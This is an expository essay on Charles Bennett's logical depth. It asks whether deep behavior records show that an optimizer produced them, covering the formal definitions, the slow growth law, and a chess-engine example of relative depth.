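# Logical depth of behavior as evidence that an optimizer produced it

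## Logical depth, optimizers and the question

Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett of IBM Research developed in the 1980s, measures the computation behind an object. An object is deep if it takes a long time to compute from its shortest description, or from any description nearly as short, and shallow otherwise. An optimizer is a process that reaches good results by some standard because it compares alternatives or steers between them. Chess programs are optimizers, and natural selection is one in a broad sense. Optimizers often do a lot of computing, so depth in a record of a system's behavior might show that an optimizer was at work. Whether it does depends on what we can infer from depth about the record's past, and on what else can produce depth.

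### Strings, programs and coin tosses

The theory applies to strings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s such as 0110. Almost anything people can record can be encoded as a string. For example, a thermostat's day becomes 1,440 bits if one writes 1 for each minute the heater is on and 0 for each minute it is off. A behavior record is a string that encodes what a system did, at a stated level of detail. Readings taken every second would give a different string, possibly with different properties.

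A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A laptop with unlimited memory would qualify. For a given universal computer, the shortest program for a string is the shortest input that makes the machine print exactly that string and halt. The length of this program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short loop can print it and the number one million takes up only 20 bits. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. This is because there are 2^N strings of N bits but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs shorter than N−10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits.

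Switching from one universal computer to another changes complexities by at most a constant, because a short simulator lets one run the other's programs. In the discussion printed with Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), a questioner named Albrecht raised the case of an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett answered that a computer with the genome built in could not fairly count as simple, and that even this machine would change complexities only by a constant, though a rather large one. A more serious limit is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program that prints a string proves that the string is not random, but a string that looks random may be the output of a small, very slow program that nobody has found.

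Algorithmic probability is the chance that the universal computer, running a program chosen by coin tosses, prints a given string and halts. Bennett pictures a monkey typing the program on a keyboard with two keys. Suppose that only two programs print a certain string, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The monkey types the first with probability 1/1,024 and the second with probability 1/4,096, so the string's algorithmic probability is 5/4,096, or about 0.0012. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is about 9.7, close to the 10 bits of the shortest program. In reality, infinitely many programs print any given string, but the negative logarithm still differs from the string's Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a constant.

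### Four strings

A million zeros are shallow. Their shortest program is a loop, and it finishes almost at once.

A string of a million coin tosses is shallow too, although its complexity is close to the maximum. Its shortest description is more or less the string itself, so the computer only has to copy it out. In the talk *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) pointed out that mixtures of the two, such as a string that alternates zeros with random bits, are also shallow.

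The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them by computing pi and discarding the first million digits. That program must do a lot of computation before it prints anything. Bennett says only that this string may be deep, because nobody has proved that an equally short program could not produce it faster.

The astronomical table comes from Bennett's 1988 paper, "Logical Depth and Physical Complexity". It lists the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a hundred years. Its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than that of the equations of motion and the starting positions, from which anyone could calculate it. People still want the table because it saves them the calculation. Bennett drew from such cases the idea that the value of a message lies in the amount of work "plausibly done by its originator" that the receiver need not repeat.

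The word "plausibly" is needed because any string can come about in many ways. Someone could have typed out the table by luck, for example. Following Occam's razor, Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of a string, and its running time as the most plausible amount of work. But a measure based on the shortest program alone would be fragile. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021), which adopts depth as a formal measure of an object's value, explains why. A simple starting pattern may need exponentially many steps to grow into an intricate configuration, while a slightly more complicated start gets there quickly, so the configuration no longer seems so hard to produce. A string therefore counts as deep only if every near-shortest program for it is slow, a condition that Bennett's formal definition makes exact.

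### A long history, not a goal

Bennett was looking for the quantity that increases when matter organizes itself, as it did when life arose on Earth. He rejected free energy because a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body, and Kolmogorov complexity because it is highest for coin tosses. He also rejected definitions based on function, such as the ability to grow, reproduce or adapt, because a dead body, a book and a fossil are complex but do none of these things. He therefore set out to measure structure and deliberately left out function, so anyone who argues from depth to an optimizer has to add function back.

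Bennett instead based depth on history. The chapter *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization* (Bennett, 1987) informally describes depth as the number of steps on the "deductive or causal path" between a thing and its plausible origin. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) still describes deep objects by the evidence they contain of "a nontrivial causal history". Even a cooling planet has a causal history, though the word "originator" in the 1988 paper may suggest a person with a purpose. Bennett offered depth as a measure of what happens without a designer. In the 1987 chapter he wrote that thermodynamic driving forces "have taken over one of the functions of God", and in 2012 he called self-organization "godless creation".

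That does not quite settle his view against optimizers, because natural selection is godless and is arguably an optimizer. His examples include both things that selection shaped and things that it did not. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) also gives one of each within a few lines. It names life, which selection shaped, as the prime example of great depth, and then offers a more formal example that nothing selected: the central column of a pattern that a simple rule generates row by row.

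### What counts as an optimizer

An objective is a rule that scores possible outputs. For example, routes through a city can be scored by travel time, and genomes by the number of surviving offspring. By one definition, an optimizer is a search process that generates candidates, scores them on an objective and keeps the best. A route planner that compares ten thousand routes and returns the quickest is an optimizer in this sense. Kumar, Petersen and Wentworth, in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, describe an optimizer more loosely as something that "produces/selects things according to some criterion".

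Under the other definition, an optimizing system tends toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. For example, a program can search for the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1, follows the slope downhill in small steps, moves to 1.4, and then closes in on 1.41421. If someone overwrites the current guess with 1.2 halfway through, the next steps bring it back. By contrast, nudging a rolling billiard ball may change where all the balls come to rest.

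The two definitions don't cover all the same cases. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley reaches a small target from many starting points without comparing anything. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", on the grounds that people care about optimization when it is surprising or impressive. Conversely, a program might find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation. It doesn't try candidates one after another, and it follows no course that anyone could push it off, but its answer is the best available. In the clear cases, the output scores well because the process compared, selected among or steered between alternatives, whereas a goal-free process just follows its rule.

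The writer on artificial intelligence Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on the result. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the outcome that a process reached, counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimization, because only 2/8 of the outcomes are at least that good. Reaching the best of a million outcomes counts as about 20 bits. Yudkowsky treats the number of bits as evidence of an optimizer, because it measures how surprising such a good outcome would be without one.

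The measure needs an objective, and it is worthless if the objective is invented after the fact. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares that the exact sequence that came up was the goal, only one outcome in 1,073,741,824 is that good, so the measure gives the coin 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the length of the objective's description. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more than the length of the statement. Stating the coin's supposed goal doesn't shorten that description at all. He also requires that no better description exist that leaves out optimization, which excludes a coin that always lands heads, since its behavior can be described without a desire for heads.

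Two objections from readers of the essay are also relevant to depth. The first was that a result's probability without an optimizer must be compared with its probability with one. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce it only once in 1,024 tries. The second was that the measure ignores effort because it doesn't count trials. A lucky guess that hits a one-in-a-million target in a single step scores 20 bits, the same as any other hit on that target. Depth has the opposite limitation, since it depends on the steps of a computation and not on how good the output is.

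### Two claims

Two claims need separate evidence. The first is that one can conclude from a deep behavior record that an optimizer produced it. The second is the converse, that optimizers produce deep behavior. Either could be true without the other. Even if every optimizer left a deep record, depth would not be evidence of an optimizer if goal-free processes left deep records just as often. In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence depends on how often optimizers leave deep records relative to goal-free processes, and the second claim covers only the rate for optimizers.

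One reason to expect optimizers to produce logically deep behavior is that a search can be very short to write down (a scoring rule and a loop) but take very long to run, which is what depth requires. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes search as a "compression trick" that replaces a policy with a search for the policy, which takes more computing time and memory. It argues that these extra demands are a reason why training would not favor search inside neural networks.

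No author appears to assert outright the reverse inference, from deep behavior to an optimizer. It is a natural extension of Bennett's idea, not an established thesis. Perhaps the nearest statement is in *Measuring Complexity* (1994), by the computer scientist Nick Szabo, which describes depth as the computation needed to produce a pattern and so to "discriminate it from other possible bit patterns". A hot gas is shallow, he writes, because the process that creates it does not discriminate between the possible configurations. Discrimination in this sense resembles selection, but it does not need an objective. A program that computes pi rules out every string except one just by following its rule, without comparing alternatives.

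Other writers infer minds or agents from the traces they leave, using signs other than logical depth. DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, proposes a study of "noosignatures", structured traces that remain recognizable as products of intelligence even if no one can recover their meaning. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) reports a definition under which an entity whose behavior fits a short formula is not an agent. This definition tests for Kolmogorov complexity, which is a poor substitute for logical depth because a series of coin tosses would pass the test and the digits of pi would fail it.

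Inferring an optimizer from logical depth risks wrongly ruling out goal-free processes, much as Paul Nelson, of the creationist Discovery Institute, wrongly ruled out natural selection. Nelson proposed to measure organisms by their "ontogenetic depth", the distance in cell divisions and differentiations from the egg to an adult that can reproduce. He argued that natural selection could not increase this depth because it acts only on reproductive output. The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied in *Creationism and Stupid Complexity Measures Make a bête noire with Two Backs* (2004) that researchers had already seen this happen in computer experiments. In his former group's experiments, selection depended only on how often a computation came out right, yet rules evolved whose dynamics formed complicated, organ-like structures that did the computing. Nelson had mistaken the difficulty of assembling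 something for proof that a known unplanned process could not assemble it.

Researchers disagree about whether behavior can settle such questions at all. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behavior alone cannot, because agency depends on what a system could do under other conditions, and outside constraints may keep the system from showing this. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, are more hopeful. Using only behavior, they apply Bayes' rule to compare two descriptions of a system, either as a "device", described directly by how it maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", described by the function it optimizes. In their toy grid world, this method classifies an object that runs in circles as a device and one that heads straight for a particular zone as an agent.

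## How depth is defined and why it is evidence of past computation

Bennett's 1988 chapter tries out three definitions of logical depth before settling on a fourth. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) traces the first printed description of the idea to a 1977 paper by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who quoted Bennett's phrase for a deep structure, "superficially random but subtly redundant". Andrei Kolmogorov had announced in 1965 that he would study objects that can be reconstructed from short programs only by "unrealistically long computations", but he never published the study.

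### From the shortest program to the final definition

The running time of a string's shortest program is an obvious but unstable measure of its depth. Suppose the shortest program for a string x has 1,000 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while another program for x has 1,003 bits and finishes in ten thousand steps. By this measure, x is a trillion steps deep. But a slight change to x, or a switch to another universal computer, might lengthen the slow program by five bits and leave the fast one unchanged. The fast program would then be the shortest, and the depth would drop to ten thousand steps. The three-bit difference is also only weak evidence that x came from the slow program rather than the fast one, since Bennett's monkey types a given 1,003-bit program an eighth as often as a given 1,000-bit one.

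Bennett's next version therefore admits programs up to s bits longer than the shortest, where s is the significance level:

depth(x, s) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

Here U(p) is the universal computer's output when it runs program p, T(p) is the running time, |p| is the program's length and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The example string has a depth of a trillion steps at s = 2 and ten thousand steps at s = 3. Because depth depends on s, a claim about depth has to state how much shorter the slow programs are than the fast ones.

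The near-shortest-program version is stable, but Bennett objected to how it treats large families of programs. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) explain in *Algorithmic statistics* that he wanted 2^k programs of n + k bits to carry the same weight as one program of n bits, because the monkey is as likely to type one of the family as to type the single shorter program. Suppose x has a single 1,000-bit program, which takes a trillion steps, and about a million (2^20) programs of 1,020 bits that take ten thousand steps each. At a significance level of 10 bits, the near-shortest-program version ignores the whole family as too long and gives x a depth of a trillion steps, even though the monkey would produce x in ten thousand steps as often as in a trillion.

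So Bennett turned to algorithmic probability, written P(x). Let Pₜ(x) be the part of it that comes from programs that halt within t steps. As t grows, Pₜ(x) rises towards P(x). Depth at significance level s becomes the time at which it comes within a factor of 2^−s of that limit:

depth(x, s) = min { t : Pₜ(x) / P(x) ≥ 2^−s }

In the example, the ratio reaches one half after ten thousand steps, so x has a depth of only ten thousand steps at any significance level of one bit or more.

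The final definition goes back to single programs but measures each one against its own shortest description:

depth(x, s) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }

The difference |p| − K(p) is the number of bits that one could save by compressing the program p. Depth is the least running time among programs that output x and are compressible by fewer than s bits. The million fast programs in the example now count, because most of them are almost incompressible. If one could shorten most of them by 10 bits, the shortened programs together would give x a probability of about 2^−990, which is too high for a string whose shortest program has 1,000 bits.

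According to Vereshchagin and Shen, the final definition and the probability version agree closely, with significance levels that differ by at most about the logarithm of s for the same running time. Bennett preferred the final definition because it seemed to give a stronger slow growth law.

The definition can also be read as a rule about explanations. A print program for the second million digits of pi consists of the digits themselves and an instruction to copy them out. It is fast, but it could be compressed from millions of bits to a few hundred. As an explanation of where the digits came from, it amounts to saying that someone happened to type them. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett calls the bits that compression would remove "ad-hoc assumptions". A string is d steps deep with s bits of significance if every explanation of it that takes fewer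 than d steps needs at least s bits of ad-hoc assumptions.

### The version that later papers quote

Many later papers quote the near-shortest-program version as though it were Bennett's definition. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2018) gives it as his Definition 1, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes logical depth as a "near-shortest-program notion". The abstract of *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) also presents this version as Bennett's, although the paper itself adopts the final definition.

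The misquotation matters for strings like the one with a million fast programs, which are deep under the near-shortest-program version but not under the final definition. For anyone inferring a history from a record, this error is more serious than its opposite, because it suggests a long past where a short one is just as likely. Nobody knows how much the two definitions can differ. Leonid Levin proved that, without a time limit, a string with many long programs also has a short one. In 2013 Antunes, Souto and colleagues called it a major open problem whether this still holds, with only a small loss, when all the programs must finish within the same time limit.

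Computational depth, which Luís Antunes, Lance Fortnow and others proposed in 2006, measures how many extra bits a program needs to print x within a fixed time. It is the difference Kᵗ(x) − K(x), where Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within time limit t, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program with no time limit. For example, K is a few hundred for a million bits of pi. If the limit leaves time for little more than copying, and no short program can meet it, Kᵗ is about a million, so the computational depth is nearly a million bits. The depth falls to almost nothing once the limit is long enough to compute pi. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* proves that computational depth and the probability version of logical depth bound each other, apart from small corrections to the number of bits. But Kᵗ depends on a single fast program, so computational depth ignores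 large families of fast programs, as the near-shortest-program version of logical depth does.

### Significance as a test

Bennett presents significance as a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that x arose in fewer than t steps. If Pₜ(x)/P(x) is below 2^−s, one can reject that hypothesis at the 2^−s level. When s is 20 bits, a fast origin is about as plausible as an event with one chance in 1,048,576.

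Bennett's ratio is a Bayesian posterior probability, unlike the result of an ordinary significance test, which measures how likely the data would be if the null hypothesis were true. The ratio is the share of fast computations among all the coin-tossed computations that print x, so it measures how likely the null hypothesis is given the data, with the monkey's typing as the prior. Bennett defends this prior by calling the set of computations that print x a "fairly-weighted microcosm" of the ways in which x could have arisen. This is reasonable up to a point, because a universal computer can simulate any process that follows computable rules. But the test also assumes that x could have had a slow origin. In a world that had existed for only a thousand steps, a record a million steps deep would have to be a fluke, however high its significance.

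Significance and depth are separate quantities, and a modest level of significance can certify a huge depth. Bennett compares this to a microscopic fossil, which can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution. The significance is limited by how far the record can be compressed. A program that simply prints the record x has about |x| − K(x) redundant bits, so at any higher significance level it counts as a plausible origin, and the depth falls to roughly the time needed to copy x out. A million-bit behavior record that no program can shorten by more than 15 bits therefore can't support a claim of great depth at 20 bits of significance. Adding random digits to the end of a deep record does little harm, but random errors scattered through it lower the significance.

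The choice of significance level can change a string's depth enormously. Antunes, Souto and colleagues proved that for every sufficiently large length there is a string whose depth changes from incomputable to computable when the level rises by one bit. Over a sequence of such strings, the drop grows faster than any computable function. A depth quoted without a significance level therefore means very little, and even with one, the depth of some strings depends heavily on the exact level chosen.

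Depth also depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing it shifts significance levels slightly, but can change running times by a polynomial. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate what another does in t, which turns a million steps into about a trillion. This makes depth a much rougher quantity than Kolmogorov complexity. We can safely distinguish a depth of a million steps from one of 10^100, but not from one of ten million.

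Quantum computers might change depths by even more. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026) points out that some states may be quick to prepare with a quantum circuit but slow to compute on an ordinary machine. A list of the prime factors of many large numbers is a plausible example, because Shor's quantum algorithm factors quickly and no known ordinary algorithm does. Such a list would be deep by Bennett's definition but might be shallow by a quantum version of it. The paper argues that the relevant model of computation for a physical object is the one that physical processes actually follow.

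### Random strings and Chaitin's omega

A random string is shallow by this definition because its print program has hardly any redundant bits, so that program counts as a plausible origin even at a low significance level.

Chaitin's omega is a more surprising example of a shallow string. It is the probability, written in binary, that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses ever halts. Anyone who knew its first n bits could work out which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt. Once the total matched the known bits, no other program of up to n bits could halt, because it would push the total too high. Omega therefore contains answers that no algorithm can work out unaided, but it is shallow because its bits are incompressible.

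The halting sequence holds the same information in a much less compact form. Its nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, describes how to recover the first n bits from the number of the first n programs that halt, which takes only about log n bits to write down. All n programs are run in parallel, and once that many have halted, the rest never will. No computable time limit is long enough for this in general, and Bennett proved that the halting sequence is "strongly deep", meaning that its depth exceeds every computable time limit.

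Juedes and colleagues connected depth with usefulness. They call a sequence weakly useful if a computer that can look up its bits can solve more than a negligible share of all computable problems within some fixed computable time limit. They proved that every such sequence is strongly deep. Omega isn't weakly useful because extracting information from it takes too long. So a string can carry very valuable information and still be shallow, if its user has to do all the computation needed to extract it.

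### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure of organization that could not increase quickly. Sterile nutrient broth will not suddenly turn into bacteria, and although it soon will if someone adds a single bacterium, the many descendants are hardly more organized than the first. He rejected using the amount of information that distant parts of an object share, because smashing a pane of glass with a hammer instantly creates a lot of it in the random but matching edges of the fragments.

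The slow growth law shows that logical depth does not have this fault. Suppose that a program q, chosen by coin tosses, turns a string x into a string y in T(q, x) steps. For any two significance levels s₂ > s₁, Bennett's 1988 chapter shows that the event

depth(y, s₂) > depth(x, s₁) + T(q, x) + c₁

has a probability below 2^−(s₂ − s₁) + c₂, with s₂ − s₁ and c₂ both in the exponent. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on the universal computer. Say that x is a million steps deep at 20 bits and that the program runs for a billion steps. The chance that y is more than 1.001 billion steps deep at 70 bits is then at most about 2^−50, or one in 10^15, if we leave the constants aside.

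Let p be the fastest program for x with fewer than s₁ redundant bits, and let q be the series of coin tosses that serves as a program for turning x into y. Running p and then q on its output prints y in about depth(x, s₁) + T(q, x) steps. If y is deeper than that at level s₂, the combined program prints y faster than any program with fewer than s₂ redundant bits can, so it must have at least s₂ redundant bits. Fewer than s₁ of these can come from p, so q must have at least s₂ − s₁ redundant bits, even given p. The probability that coin tosses have this many redundant bits is at most about 2^−(s₂ − s₁).

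The same bound applies to deterministic processes. The monkey types any given program of m bits with probability 2^−m, so a program can't be one of the exceptions if m is clearly smaller than s₂ − s₁. A short, fast rule therefore never makes a shallow string deep at a much higher significance level. A long program can do so by printing a deep string it contains, but such a program is already deep.

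Two strings that are shallow separately can be deep together, which is an apparent exception to the law. Suppose x is a deep string, r is a random string of the same length, and a third string has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The third string looks like coin tosses, and both it and r are shallow by themselves. Together they are deep, because anyone can quickly recover x from the pair. This doesn't violate the law, because the starting material is the pair, which was deep before anyone joined its halves. A behavior record may likewise look shallow in each half and be deep as a whole.

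*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a short proof for infinite sequences that uses probabilities instead of redundant bits. Let m(x) be the algorithmic probability of a finite string x with no time limit, and let p be any computable rule that assigns each string a probability, with a total of at most 1. A high ratio m(x)/p(x) means that x is much more probable under m than under p. A sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable p, this ratio grows without limit as x ranges over longer and longer initial segments of the sequence.

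Now let F be a transformation that always yields an output, and for which one can compute the full, finite list of inputs that lead to any given output. Define q(y) as the sum of p(x) over all inputs x that F turns into y. Bienvenu and Porter then construct a new function:

m′(x) = p(x) · m(F(x)) / q(F(x))

For all the inputs that lead to one output y, the values of p add up to q(y), so the values of m′ add up to m(y). Over all strings, then, m′ adds up to at most 1. An algorithm can also approximate m′ from below, and m is at least as large as any function with these two properties, apart from a constant factor c. Hence m′(x) ≤ c · m(x), which rearranges to:

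m(F(x)) / q(F(x)) ≤ c · m(x) / p(x)

If the ratio grows without limit for the outputs, it must also do so for the inputs, so a strongly deep output needs a strongly deep input. The same paper proves that the probability of computing a strongly deep sequence from coin tosses is zero, even for a machine with unlimited time. The probability is positive for sequences that are deep only relative to one fixed time limit, as one would expect if enough computation can produce depth up to any fixed limit.

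If a behavior record has great depth at high significance, the law implies that the process that produced it probably either did a long computation or worked from something already deep, as a photocopier does when copying an astronomical table.

### Ambitious and cryptic objects

Bennett calls an object ambitious if a universal computer given it as input runs for a long time and eventually halts. The shortest program for a deep string is ambitious but shallow. It may run for a trillion steps, but because it is the shortest program, it has almost no redundancy and looks like coin tosses. An ambitious object determines a long computation without being evidence that anyone has carried it out. If an engineer types in a short program for a week-long search, the record of the keystrokes may be shallow, and only the results that the computer prints can be deep.

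A cryptic object is one whose explanation, a near-shortest program that produces it, is hard to find from the object. Depth concerns the work of running such a program, and an object can be cryptic without being deep. For example, a good stream cipher can stretch a 128-bit key into a million random-looking bits in a fraction of a second. Those bits are shallow, because the key and the cipher's short program produce them quickly. But if the cipher is secure, recovering the key from the bits may mean trying something like 2^128 keys. So if even a long search finds no short program for a record, that is not a sign of depth, because the record may be random, or it may be cryptic and quick to produce.

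### Strings that are provably deep

Some strings are deep by construction, although the digits of pi may turn out to be shallow. Semenov and colleagues describe a simple way to build a deep string using a diagonal argument, which produces a string that differs from everything on a list. Their procedure takes a length n and a time limit T, simulates every program shorter than n bits for T steps, and crosses out every n-bit string that one of them prints. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^n shorter programs, so at least one string survives. The procedure outputs the first survivor in alphabetical order.

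This string has a short description, namely the procedure together with the numbers n and T. Yet no program shorter than n bits prints it within T steps. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) restates Bennett's own version of the construction, in which the string has depth T at a significance level of

n − K(T) − O(log n)

where O(log n) stands for a correction of at most a constant times log n. The limit T must be larger than n, or there would be no time even to rule out the print program. It should also be easy to describe, because every bit needed to specify T comes off the significance. A billion is a good choice, whereas a long number with random digits would use up much of it. Since nobody can compute K(T) in general, nobody can compute the exact significance level either.

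The method requires too much computation to be useful in practice. To produce a 1,000-bit string with a depth of a billion steps, it has to simulate about 2^1000 (roughly 10^301) programs for up to a billion steps each, or around 10^310 steps in total. The method proves that deep strings exist at almost every combination of length and depth, but nothing in nature could have made one this way.

In principle, one can prove that a string that one did not generate is deep by listing every program that prints it quickly and finding a compressed version of each, though this takes exponential effort. It is impossible in general to prove that a string is shallow, even when it is, because the proof would have to show that some program that prints it quickly cannot be compressed, and no algorithm can establish this for programs beyond a limited length.

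### Unproved assumptions about producing depth

The slow growth law needs no unproved assumptions, so the inference from a deep record to a long computation is mathematically rigorous, at least for the idealized computer. But a long computation may not leave a deep record, because some other program might reach the same output by a shortcut. Showing that a realistic process produces much depth requires ruling out all such shortcuts, which current mathematics can rarely do.

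The difficulty is closely tied to whether P equals PSPACE. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE is the class that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE looks far larger, because a machine with n bits of memory can pass through up to 2^n states before it repeats itself. But if P equaled PSPACE, a much faster program could always compute the final state of such a run, so a system could never create more depth than some polynomial in the memory it used. Bennett wrote in 2012 that, because the question was open, nobody could exhibit a system that provably does better. The diagonal procedure is not a counterexample, because simulating a program for T steps may take about T units of memory.

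Bennett is more optimistic if strong pseudorandom functions exist. These functions are quick to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient test can tell them from random ones. Under this assumption, he argues, a process can create a deep object in time polynomial in its depth, using memory polynomial in the logarithm of the depth. For a depth of a trillion steps, that logarithm is about 40, so if the exponent were 2, the memory would be on the order of 1,600 bits. He adds that some physical processes would then produce deep objects efficiently.

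This assumption is stronger than the claim that P differs from PSPACE. Searching through all possible keys takes a long time but little memory, so if P equaled PSPACE, an efficient algorithm could replace that search and break every pseudorandom function. Most complexity theorists believe that strong pseudorandom functions exist, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that they exist or settled whether P equals PSPACE.

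## Whose work the depth of a behavior record shows

A photocopy of an astronomical table is as deep as the original, although the photocopier did none of the computation that produced the table. Likewise, when a system's behavior is deep, the computation may have happened inside the system or somewhere else long before. To find out where, an observer first has to decide which string represents the behavior and which other strings to take as given.

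### One game of chess as three different strings

An observer could record one player's part in a chess game as a list of moves, or as a table of the move the player would make in every possible position. The observer could also record only the resulting state of the world, which here is the final position on the board.

These strings differ enormously in size. On the blog *Theoretically Good with Computers*, Cognetta examined the first game of the 2024 world championship match between Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren, using the method that the chess site Lichess uses to compress stored games. The method averages about 4.4 bits per move, so one player's 42 moves take up about 185 bits. The final position needs even fewer, since 149 bits are enough to number every legal chess position. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* estimates this count by testing 2 million randomly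 sampled positions for legality. A table with a move for each position would take up more than 10^45 bits.

The list and the final position are too short to show much by themselves. According to Bennett, depth becomes reasonably robust only when a message is longer than the program one simple universal computer needs to simulate another, typically a few thousand bits. The final position also leaves out most of the game. Two beginners might have reached it by chance, or someone might have set up the pieces by hand.

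Suppose the player is a chess engine whose program, including all its stored data, takes up 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. The program is about 10^37 times shorter than the table, so a program that prints the table is hugely redundant, and the table may well be deep. A list of moves, however, must cover many games before it is longer than the engine's program. At 185 bits per game, the engine would have to play more than 430,000 games, assuming that no shorter program plays the same moves. A list of fewer games may be shallow no matter how long the engine took to compute each move.

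Some choices of encoding make little difference to depth. A fast program can turn a list of moves into a series of board diagrams and back, so by the slow growth law neither can be much deeper than the other. Similarly, Bienvenu and Porter note that the halting sequence is still strongly deep after all its 0s and 1s are swapped. But an encoding that takes a lot of computing can add depth. If the observer marks each move as good or bad after an hour of computer analysis, the marks may be deep even if the player moved at random.

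An observer could also pick a strange level of detail that makes a record look deep. In the discussion printed with Bennett's paper, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann said that for short messages one should fix the language and the level of detail at the start. Another physicist, Wojciech Zurek, argued that observers who communicate easily will agree on which levels of detail are simple. That may limit the problem, but choosing the encoding before looking at the behavior is still safer.

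### Relative depth

Bennett's 1988 chapter also defines depth relative to data that the observer already has. If x is that data, the depth of y relative to x is

depth(y given x, s) = min { T(p) : U(p, x) = y and |p| − K(p given x) < s }

The computer now reads x along with the program p, but x doesn't count toward the program's length. The definition also makes x available when measuring redundancy, using K(p given x), the length of the shortest program that prints p when given x. If x and y are yesterday's and today's copies of the same astronomical table, y is shallow relative to x.

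In the chess example, the observer might start by taking the rules as given. Written as plain text, the move "Nb2" takes up 24 bits. Someone who knows the rules can instead number the legal moves, and in a position with 49 of them a number takes less than 6 bits. Lichess' *Developer update* explains that its method uses knowledge of chess to do better than general-purpose compression. The method orders the moves by rough guesses about their quality and gives shorter codes to the more likely ones. These savings take almost no computing, so they are not evidence of depth, but they leave fewer bits that could contain such evidence.

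When measuring the depth of one player's moves, the opponent's moves should usually be given too. Otherwise the record covers both players, and a beginner who played a strong engine might get credit for the engine's work.

Taking the player's own program as given has a more surprising effect, which is to make the moves deeper. Suppose the engine is deterministic and searches for an hour before each move. By itself, the 185-bit list of its moves is shallow, because listing them is much cheaper than describing the engine. But an observer who has the engine and the opponent's moves can describe the replies in a few bits by saying "run the engine". Relative to this data, the list is redundant by nearly 185 bits. If no shortcut exists, every program with less redundancy than that has to carry out the searches, so the moves are deep relative to the engine. (In practice, Bennett's overhead of a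 few thousand bits means that one would need a series of games.)

Shortcuts can weaken this evidence considerably. Suppose the engine makes a quick guess before each search, and the guess matches its final choice in 35 of the 42 positions. A program could make the same guesses and correct the other seven. The corrections would take about 45 bits, including 25 to identify which positions need correcting. This program is fast and has only about 45 redundant bits, so the evidence that anyone carried out the long searches falls from 185 bits to 45.

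The record's length should also be treated as data. Printing a string takes at least one step per bit, so its depth is never much below its length, as *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) points out. A depth of a million steps is therefore unremarkable for a million-bit record. Comparing depth with length corrects for this, but the length itself may also carry information. Counting a run of n zeros quickly gives n, so if n is deep, the slow growth law implies that the run can't be much shallower. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) notes that such a string is still always shallow relative to its length.

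An observer could do a long calculation, get the number n, and then record a switched-off heater for exactly n minutes. The record would be all zeros, and any depth it had would come from the observer's decision about when to stop recording. Taking n as given removes this depth. The effect is small in practice, since even the length of a trillion zeros can encode only about 40 bits. If the actor decides when to stop, as a chess player does by resigning, that decision is part of the behavior and belongs in the record as an action.

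Comparing depth with length can also change which record looks impressive. A computer could in principle fill in the table of a perfect chess player's moves by working backwards from all the checkmates, visiting each position a limited number of times. That would take 10^45 steps or more, but perhaps only a few hundred times as many as printing the table. A record of the player's moves in just a thousand of those positions, with the positions taken as given, has only a few thousand bits, yet there may be no way to compute it that avoids most of the same calculation. Relative to its length, the small sample could be far deeper than the full table.

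### Fast actors

An actor starts with a program and memory, receives inputs and acts for t steps. If t is small and the behavior is deep, then with high probability the actor already contained deep material or received it in its inputs. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) states the slow growth law in this form, reasoning from deep output back to deep input.

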